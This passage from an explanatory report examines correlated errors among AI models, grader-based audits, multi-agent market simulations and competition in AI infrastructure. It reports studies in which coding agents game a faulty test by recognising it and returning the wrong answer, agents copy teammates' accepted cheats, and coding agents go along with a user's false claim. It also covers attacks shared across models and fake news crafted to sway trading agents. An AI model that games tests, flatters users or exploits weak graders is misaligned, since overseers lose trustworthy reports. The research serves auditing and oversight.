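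Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

- CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree about 81% of the time, nearly always because both were right. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their CAPA score is about (0.90 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 0.47. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

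Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and the researchers concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) measured how often 37 models chose the same wrong answer on a test of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular wrong answer would have drawn about 23% of the models. Its actual share varied by question, spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

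*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among the models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

All of these results come from multiple-choice tests, but people mostly use language models to produce free text. Goel and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions because researchers still lack a good way to score similarity in free text.

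### From shared errors to job applicants

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 real CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated some of the pairs themselves. When a model's rating differed from the human rating, other models' ratings tended to differ in the same direction. For two models from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65.

They then simulated a market in which every firm has the same vacancy and interviews its top 25% of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the twentieth power) would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down.

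When the simulation limited each firm to one hire and each applicant to one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the few applicants the model favoured had several offers to choose from. Firms did worst with a single model, since the best applicants were more likely to go unhired. They did best with the newest model from each company, because those models were more accurate than a random selection of models, even though their errors were more similar.

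### When auditors use one model to check another

Auditors who can't read thousands of answers may use a language model to grade them. Shared errors then weaken the audit, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model under test will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model, from Meta, as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

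The natural remedy is to use a grader from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this idea on 15 downloadable models from five families. Each model judged whether thousands of statements were true. The share of false statements that two models both accept follows exactly from their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

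- both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 10% of false statements, shared errors would fall from 4.2% to 3.3%, according to the formula. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce shared errors by more, to 2.0%.

In the tests, the benefit of pairing models from different families was small and unreliable. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity in two ways. With one method, pairs from different families shared errors on 8.9% of false statements, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With the other, mixed pairs shared errors slightly more often, at 8.9% against 8.4%. An auditor would do better to choose a grader for its accuracy than for having a different maker. Adding more graders doesn't help much either.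 Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much information as two independent votes.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Shared errors could also spread to people who rely on AI for advice. Spiro (2026) studied this in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, using 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, each gave a probability of "yes" for these questions. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the effective-number formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro's figure is 1.3).

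A correlation as high as 0.77 can arise even when forecasters guess independently, because every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Suppose two people who know nothing pick probabilities independently, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (a variance of 0.04). If half the questions resolve as "yes", the outcome has a variance of 0.25, and the correlation between the two people's errors is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is fair only if the research behind it measured errors in the same way.

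To test whether the models' errors had spread to people, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, which the models' answers partly reflect. After adjusting for this, the community's forecasts moved only 0.2 percentage points towards the models' answers for every 10 points of initial difference between them, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

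This is weak evidence that people are unaffected by the models' errors, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters. Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT existed, people's biases across five topics resembled the models' biases, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may therefore have learned their errors from people. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT's release, but with so few topics that could be chance.

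### Shared weaknesses to attack

Models can also share flaws that appear only when somebody tries to misuse them. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the smallest number of different attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. For a pool of ten models, the score is 0.1 if one attack defeats them all and 1 if defeating all ten takes a different attack for each. In both cases, separate security tests would find a weakness in every model.

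The score fell when models learned from the outputs of the same stronger model, a common way to improve cheaper models. In a pool of eight language models, the average number of attacks needed to defeat them all fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a pool of ten smaller models, the score for defeating 85% of the pool fell by 15%, while the models' average resistance to attack fell by only 5.3%. An auditor of one model would have seen only the smaller decline. The pools are small, and the true number of attacks needed may be lower because the researchers could count only the attacks they found.

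### How much agreement should one expect?

Most of these studies compare the observed agreement between models with the agreement expected from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this baseline cannot be set neutrally. It reanalyses data from an earlier paper by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also co-wrote.

Suppose two models answer the same 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each model gets 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong. Neither model influences the other, and their errors are independent on questions of equal difficulty.

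| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Both wrong, if errors are independent | 1% | 25% | 9% |
| Both wrong, in fact | 1% | 25% | 13% |

An analyst who knows only that each model is wrong on 30% of the questions would expect both to be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them, but both are wrong on 13%. The correlation between their errors is (0.13 − 0.09) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.19, and it comes entirely from mixing easy and hard questions.

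Question difficulty could also make better models look more alike. If two improved models get 1% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones wrong, again independently, the correlation between their errors rises to 0.23. This effect could partly explain the trend Goel and colleagues found, though their own check suggested that difficulty played a small role.

A tempting wrong answer can have a similar effect on the results of Kim and colleagues. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and a model that errs picks the most tempting one 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. If two such models err independently, then when both are wrong they will choose the same option 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time, which is almost the same as the figure from HELM.

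Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts the chance of a correct answer. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so that tempting wrong answers would count as difficult too. Then they subtracted the predictions from the actual results and checked whether the differences were still correlated between models. On both leaderboards, the correlations were much smaller once they accounted for difficulty, and some became slightly negative.

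That could mean the models were never very alike. But the method has to infer difficulty from the same models' answers, so it treats a question as hard when many of them miss it. In the example with 100 questions, the hard half might be easy for any human. If all the models have the same gap in their training data, questions about the missing material will look hard, and the adjustment will remove from the result the shared weakness the analyst was looking for.

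Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by changing which models they included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. As they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's became visible, because the models now disagreed enough to show which questions were hard only for OpenAI's. The same happened with 40 closely related programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the available models are part of it.

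Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement while still treating the models as independent. The analyst must therefore decide which causes of agreement don't count as monoculture. Jo and colleagues can't say whether there is a monoculture for HELM, but they conclude that there is some for Hugging Face, because the models' clusters match their developers and origins better than the subjects they are good at.

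The objection is strong against claims about "excess" agreement, but it doesn't change the count of people whom every system fails. All three services failed on the same 780 texts, whatever the cause. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty partly for this reason, and partly because a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person.

The remedy for shared errors depends on their cause. A wider choice of models won't help if a photograph is too blurred for anyone to read, but it might if all the existing models learned from data with the same gap. Comparing models with people can help distinguish these cases, and the results so far are mixed. On the skin images that both dermatologists got right, the AI models failed together no more often than they would if their errors were independent. But the commercial services all failed on some faces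 whose expression was clear to nearly all of the ten people who labelled them.

### Pooling the answers from single-system audits

If auditors of different products recorded every decision on a common test, as in the example of the ten lenders, they would already have the data needed for these measurements. Kim and colleagues point out that the data used to evaluate models one at a time are enough to calculate how their errors overlap, and they encourage leaderboards to track the overlap continuously. Goel and colleagues want developers to publish their models' answers to each question alongside the overall scores.

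An auditor of a single system who already has access to the product as customers use it could run a common test on that version, whereas leaderboards mostly test bare models. The products that employers and lenders use have their own instructions, filters and cut-off scores, which can change the results. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether coding agents would go along with a user's false claim without pointing out the contradiction. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six runs in Google's own coding tool and in all six runs in another company's.

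Besides the decisions, the auditor would record the product's scores, its version and settings, and the test date. A central body could then combine the files into a table like the one Toups and colleagues used and count the cases that every product gets wrong. If such cases make up 1% of all cases, a test of 10,000 will find about 100, give or take 20. If they make up 0.1%, the test will find about 10, give or take 6, so the body would need a larger test or extra cases from small groups that might otherwise go unnoticed.

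Running the test should be cheap. Parikh gave identical short tests to dozens of models at a median cost of three cents per model, and the coding tests cost about two dollars per set-up. A test with 10,000 job applications would cost more, but most of the expense would probably come from writing good cases and agreeing on the right answers. Parikh also warns that public test questions can end up in training data. The central body would therefore have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

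Auditors could detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by testing models on pairs of opposite statements. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one statement is that 61 is below 72 and the other is that it is above 72. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error, because one of the statements is false. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% was false. The check misses cases in which both models accept only the false statement.

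Deciding who would hold the data is harder. Each auditor has only its own clients' answers, and vendors have good reason to withhold theirs from competitors, who could use thousands of answers to imitate the product. A trade association would depend on the companies whose shared failures it would have to report. The best candidates are a regulator for the sector or a public testing institute, with the legal power to demand the answers and a duty to keep them confidential. In New York, DCWP could do this, but its current rule requires only a published summary of rates and ratios.

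This body would need to hold the secret cases with their correct answers, every product's answers, and a register of which employers or lenders use which version. Without the register, it couldn't tell whether two products that fail together serve 2% of the market or 90%. It could give outside researchers the answers with vendors' names removed, so they could try different baselines. As Jo and colleagues advise, it should choose products of varied origin, justify its baselines by how it thinks the products work rather than by the results they give, and report whether its conclusions depend on the baseline. Security results would need tighter control. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, for example, have kept the attacks they used private.

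The central body could avoid handling personal data by using invented or anonymised cases, but then it couldn't measure how many real applicants are rejected by every employer they apply to. To measure that, it would have to collect actual decisions from many employers and match them by person. Only a public authority with a clear legal mandate is likely to get permission to hold such records.

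## Simulations with many AI agents

Most of the tests described so far used a fixed list of cases, so one model's mistake could not change the case that the next model saw. But in a market, a trader who sells because of a misreading lowers the price, which may lead others to sell. To study such feedback, researchers put many AI agents, meaning models that take actions as well as answer questions, into one simulated market, fund or team and let them react to one another.

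### Traders that act alike

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with language models as traders. They split each trade into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The remainder is whatever the gap doesn't explain, such as a reaction to a recent price rise or to an analyst's opinion. With many traders, independent remainders cancel out, but correlated ones leave the same floor of ρσ² that limits the benefit of averaging many models.

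To measure the correlation, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which differed in the price gap, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. Each model responded five times to each scenario. The researchers averaged its trades, subtracted the part that the price gap could explain, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more alike in pairs with higher scores on general ability tests. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over even a very large number of these models would remove only about half of the variance in a single model's remainder, about as much as averaging over two independent traders would.

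The statistical evidence is weaker than 21 pairs might suggest. Each model appears in six of the pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. A standard regression treats the pairs as independent observations and so overstates the certainty of the result. The finding about companies is based on even fewer pairs. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so whichever seven took part, only three pairs came from the same company. Kim and colleagues, who compared hundreds of models, did find more agreement between models from the same company.

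A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Suppose all models react to analysts' views in the same sensible way, which gives their trades a shared variance of 1. Each model also makes random slips with a variance of 1, so the correlation between two models' remainders is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. If better models react in the same way but make smaller slips, with a variance of 0.25, the correlation rises to 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. The floor, which is the shared variance that averaging across models can't remove, is still 1. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises with ability only if the growth in correlation outweighs the fall in variance. They show how the correlation changes with ability but give a single floor for the whole panel.

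When the agents have good information, acting alike can help. In the second experiment, the true value of a single asset jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. The more noise traders the researchers replaced with language models, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

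When only language models traded, the average distance between price and value was 1.33 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Anthropic's more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet did worst because it placed smaller orders in response to the same gap between price and value. All of the agents had an easier job than real traders because the simulation gave them a noisy estimate of the asset's true value.

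In the third experiment, every agent also read eight comments about the market in each round. When the comments were mixed, the models still traded well. In the hostile version, all eight comments said that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets made up entirely of language models, the price was then five to seven times as far from the true value as with noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed.

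The comments almost guarantee this result. An agent that followed them would value an asset worth 120 at between 84 and 96, and would sell it at 100. So the experiment measures how readily a model believes a unanimous false story. It doesn't test whether similarity between different models causes harm, because each market contained copies of only one model. The researchers ran each condition three times, and five times in the second experiment, always with the same two jumps in value. A few runs can show that such a large effect exists in this simulation, but not how much it would vary in other markets.

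### Could an audit detect the shared risk?

Ross and colleagues write that a model could top every standard test while adding to this shared risk, and that "no current audit would detect it". They infer this from what standard tests measure and didn't examine any audits. The claim is right about an audit that reports only one model's scores. But the researchers tested each model separately and compared the answers afterwards, so auditors could detect the correlation if they all used the same 64 scenarios and pooled the answers.

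An auditor could find the weakness seen in the third experiment by showing a single agent the false comments and checking whether it sold an underpriced asset. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes one such test, in which a system writes fake financial news and refines it according to an agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. The auditor still wouldn't know how many other traders use agents that have the same weakness and read the same news. That number matters because one deceived trader mostly loses its own money, while thousands could move the price.

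### Ten copies of one forecaster

Extra traders can improve a market's price if they bring new information. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra copies of a model help in this way. In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price of each answer serves as the crowd's estimate of the chance that it is right. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each began with $100 and bet on 50 questions with two possible answers. They could see the current price before each bet.

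The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so by the effective-number formula the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The margin of error on the market's figure was about five percentage points, so the nine extra copies didn't help but may not have reduced accuracy. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies also did no better than a single copy.

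An auditor could have predicted much of this from one model. Copies of a model differ only because their outputs are sampled partly at random, so asking one model the same questions many times shows how closely its copies' answers would match. Begin and colleagues did this for four models, without any market, and found an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model. The average between different models was 0.40, and at that correlation ten forecasters would be about as informative as 2.2 independent ones.

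Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. They compared small and large versions of the model Tulu 3 before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. But the large version's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, so the more uniform model might still be better for a market.

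The operator's instructions also affect the correlation. When the researchers gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, it fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. The measured correlations may be unusually high because the questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions that models tend to pick up in training. The agents also followed a fixed betting rule and were nearly always 90–100% confident, while a real trader might learn to bet less after losing.

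### A run on a simulated fund

Investors can also fail together because each has to guess what the others will do. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies this by simulating a fund with 50 investors. Twenty always stay, and the other 30 are AI agents that choose between withdrawing 1 now and waiting for a later payment. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so every withdrawal hurts those who stay. The later payment also depends on the strength of the fund's investments, θ, which runs from 0 to 1.

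When θ is 0.6, an agent that waits gets 1.20 if nobody leaves, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 agents all leave, so waiting is better only if enough others wait too. Regardless of what the others do, an agent should leave when θ is below 0.5 and wait when it is above 0.77.

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. Some used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. They started with no knowledge of the game and learned from their payoffs over 500,000 rounds. The others were separate copies of DeepSeek's language model R1, which read a description of the game and reasoned about it. A lone investor of either kind roughly followed the strategy that is best in theory, leaving when θ was below about 0.5 and staying when it was above.

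The Q-learning agents made mistakes when the researchers added a risk of default. The fund now paid waiting investors nothing with probability 1 − θ and paid them more otherwise, so the average payment stayed the same. The agents then withdrew their money even at some values of θ above 0.77. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too.

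At a θ of 0.8, waiting is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays, but each default cuts an agent's estimate of that value by 10%. Five defaults in a row lower the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from leaving. The agent then leaves, and because it experiments less as training goes on, it has few chances to correct the estimate. A default affects all the agents that waited, so their estimates all become too low at the same time.

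However, this explanation doesn't require other investors. The test of a single investor left out default risk, and an auditor who included it would probably find the fault without simulating many investors.

Default risk made almost no difference to the language models, because they calculated average payoffs. They had trouble at middle values of θ, where identical copies with identical instructions made different guesses about one another. At a θ of 0.55, some copies stayed because they expected everybody to stay, while others left because they expected the rest to leave. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true figure, each left if its estimate fell below a cut-off, and withdrawals closely matched the theory.

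Anand and colleagues conclude in their summary on the ECB's website, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), that the type of AI is itself a source of instability. They want regulators to collect data on which types investors use.

### Do language models herd?

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) found much more panic. In one simulation, 15 copies of a model decide in each of 12 rounds whether to keep their money in a bank. Each copy sees the bank's condition after the previous round, and the bank survives if enough copies keep their money in it. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of runs. In a similar simulation, where lenders decide whether to renew a company's loans, the company failed in 83% of runs.

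Several differences in setup may explain why these results conflict with the ECB paper's. Fu and colleagues deliberately set the bank's finances near the tipping point, so the 77% figure is not a forecast for ordinary banks. But when they made conditions easier for four of the models, the bank still survived only 3 of 20 runs. Their depositors also see withdrawals build up from round to round, while the ECB paper's investors all decide at the same time, and only once.

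In the simulation by Fu and colleagues, each agent also states a probability of withdrawing, and the computer uses it to decide at random whether the agent withdraws. If 15 depositors each say 5%, there is a 54% chance that at least one withdraws in the first round. If that happens, the others then see a weaker bank.

The choice of model also matters. The ECB paper used only a DeepSeek model. In Fu and colleagues' bank-run simulation, DeepSeek's model was the only one of seven that saved the bank in all five trials, and four of the others lost it every time. But the same DeepSeek model failed in all five trials of the loan simulation, while Claude Sonnet, which had lost the bank every time, succeeded in three. Certifying that a model behaves safely in a bank run would therefore reveal little about how it behaves as a lender.

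The failure rate also depended on the rules. With the same models, it fell from 77% to 26% when depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. An auditor who examined only the models could not have predicted this drop.

Research on herding in a stricter sense is more reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, used language models to repeat classic experiments in which investors have private information but can also follow market trends. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. It puts information cascades, in which investors ignore what they know and copy the crowd, at no more than 9% of the models' decisions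 and about 20% of the professionals'.

Hansen and Lee also found that they could induce the models to herd. By contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that language-model traders have pronounced human-like biases, which combine to produce familiar market-wide patterns.

| Study | What agents learn about the others | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Market trends, alongside private information | Mostly rely on private information |
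| Anand and colleagues | Nothing before they decide | Identical copies split in the middle range |
| Fu and colleagues | The bank's condition after each round | Most runs end in failure |
| Ross and colleagues | The market price, alongside shared comments | Trade well or badly together, depending on the comments |

The disagreement is partly about what "herding" means. For Hansen and Lee, an agent herds if it sets aside its own information to follow others. Agents that never do this may still all sell at once if they use similar models and read the same bad news. So language models could copy one another less than people do and still act alike more often.

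It is uncertain whether agents copy others more in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* notes that no experiment has tested this under market stress. In the study by Fu and colleagues, depositors did become more likely to withdraw as their bank weakened, but leaving a weak bank can be sensible even for someone who ignores what others do.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

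Other agents can also influence whether an agent follows its instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions to report an impossible task and not to use tricks such as writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the wrong answer.

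Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. The share was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared file, and 4% among agents whose shared file contained only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

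Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the rest grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and those without one cheated 2% of the time. But when Vaid gave the networks a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

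Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour, and a cheating rate of 7% would have been a poor guide to one of 94%. But many of the experiments had no live group. Instead, an agent received a file containing a cheat that another agent had written earlier, a setup that an auditor of a single model could easily use. Vaid recommends that tests of advanced models let them see other agents' graded work. Such tests would distinguish between models that look equally honest when tested alone. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

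The auditor would have to use the customer's actual instructions, because small changes to them can affect how often agents cheat. Among agents that had seen no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Even a thorough test would estimate only how likely one agent is to copy another. How far a cheat spreads also depends on who reads whose work and whether anybody warns the others. An auditor can learn this only from the organisation that runs the agents.

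### From simulated markets to real ones

A simulation can show that a mechanism works under stated conditions, and it lets researchers change one condition at a time. It can't give the probability of a crash in a real market unless that market's conditions match the simulated ones. Ross and colleagues' simulated market had one asset, a true value fixed from outside the market and a simple rule for how orders moved the price. In a real market, other traders might spot the mispricing and buy, or they might be unable to borrow the money to do so.

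*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) shows that crashes in its simulated markets depended heavily on the conditions. Prices fell further in crashes when the agents decided faster or when there were fewer value traders, who buy when an asset looks cheap. At most 24% of runs ended in a crash in markets 2, 5 and 10 times as deep, where it takes larger orders to move the price, even with proportionally more agents. Variety among the agents could make a crash more likely. One wave of selling became a crash in every run when the agents had different investing styles, including momentum traders that sell as prices fall, but in none when all 400 agents shared a prompt.

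To apply such results, a regulator would need to know how many accounts let AI agents trade the same asset, which models and instructions the agents use, how often they decide and how much money they control. Some of this information exists. The broker Robinhood reported its number of AI-run trading accounts in September 2026, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that 1,500 agents would be about 1% of that number. Auditors of individual products could report the agents' models, instructions and decision times, while brokers and exchanges have the data on accounts and orders.

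*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining simulations with data from real use, and testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. This advice is for organisations that control all their agents, and so can start with a few and stop if they misbehave. Nobody has that control over a whole market, so a regulator would have to compare the simulations with what traders already do.

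For now, the records for that comparison are poor. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision, including the agent's inputs, its memory and the version of the model. After a sudden fall in prices, exchange records would show which accounts sold and when, but without the agents' own records, investigators would struggle to tell whether the agents had copied one another, acted on the same false report or each had a good reason to sell.

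## Market studies and pricing data on market power

Market power is a firm's ability to charge more, or offer less, than it could if its customers had good alternatives. Suppose an auditor finds that a hiring tool is accurate, secure and fair to men and women. Employers who dislike a price rise can buy from someone else if the tool has 4% of the market, but they may have to pay the higher price if it has 40% and only a few rivals. The auditor would write the same report in both cases because the tool is the same.

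Economists and competition authorities study market power with data on whole markets, such as sales, prices, costs and contracts. Unlike the simulations of AI traders, this evidence comes from real firms, but it rarely isolates a single cause.

### Measuring concentration

The most common measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. As the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) explains, an analyst squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results. For four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

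- index = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index, and a market with a great many small firms scores close to zero. US authorities call a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated if it scores above that. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger is likely to increase market power if it raises the index by more than 100. If the two smallest of the four firms merged, the index would rise by 400.

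Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 for the four firms. This resembles the effective number of independent models, but the two can differ widely. For example, twenty-five vendors with 4% each have an index of only 400, but if they all sell the same underlying model, they may make the same errors, as if they were a single decision-maker.

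Market shares depend on how the analyst defines the market. Jeff Bezos, for example, told the US Congress in 2020 that Amazon had less than 1% of a $25 trillion global market (Snyder 2024, *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*). A narrower definition would have given a larger share. A hiring tool designed for hospitals might have 4% of all hiring software sales but 40% of sales to hospitals. The larger figure matters if hospitals can't easily use a general tool instead, and an analyst would have to learn that from the hospitals.

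### Partnerships and the power to demand documents

In April 2024, the CMA, the UK's competition authority, reported "real concerns" about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other businesses adapt for their own products. It had found more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same six firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It worried that firms controlling computing power, data or talent could keep them from rivals, and that firms with popular apps and platforms could steer customers' choice of model. It also worried that partnerships could strengthen both kinds of firm.

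The concentration index can miss such ties. If the firm with 30% of the imaginary market buys a large minority stake in the firm with 20%, the index stays at 3,000, while a full merger would raise it to 4,200. An authority has to read the contracts to judge how much influence a stake gives the buyer.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could do this because Section 6(b) of its founding law lets it order companies to answer questions even when it isn't investigating a suspected offence. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) combines their answers with public information. AI developers need a great deal of computing power, which cloud providers rent out from their data centres. The table gives the publicly reported sums.

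| Partnership | Cloud provider's investment | Developer's promised spending on that provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The confidential documents added details that the companies had not disclosed. Documents from several companies suggested that they saw their investments and the developers' promised spending as linked, although at least one company had stated publicly that these were separate deals. One cloud provider put the spending first in a list of reasons for the partnership. At least one contract effectively prevented a developer from releasing a new model on its own service before releasing it on its partner's cloud. The partnerships also gave cloud providers access to information such as developers' finances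 and customer usage, which could help them build competing products.

An organisation-level audit of Anthropic could have covered its contracts with both Amazon and Google, but only with Anthropic's cooperation, and it would not have included OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The FTC could compare all three contracts, but its staff drew no legal conclusions and removed names from many of the findings to protect trade secrets. In the UK, the CMA opened merger inquiries in 2024 into Microsoft's deal with the developer Inflection and into both of Anthropic's partnerships. The FTC reports that the CMA later closed all three inquiries. A merger inquiry concerns one deal, so closing it doesn't establish that the market is competitive.

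### Shares in chips and cloud computing

*Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), collects market shares for the layers beneath the models. The last column of the table shows the lowest value the index could have with the reported share, because other firms' shares would only add to it.

| Layer | Reported share | Lowest possible index |
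|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the circuits of AI chips | ASML, all | 10,000 |
| Manufacture of AI chips | TSMC, 99% | 9,801 |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) for AI | Nvidia, over 80% | 6,400 |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | SK Hynix, over 50% | 2,500 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, over 60% together | 1,200 |

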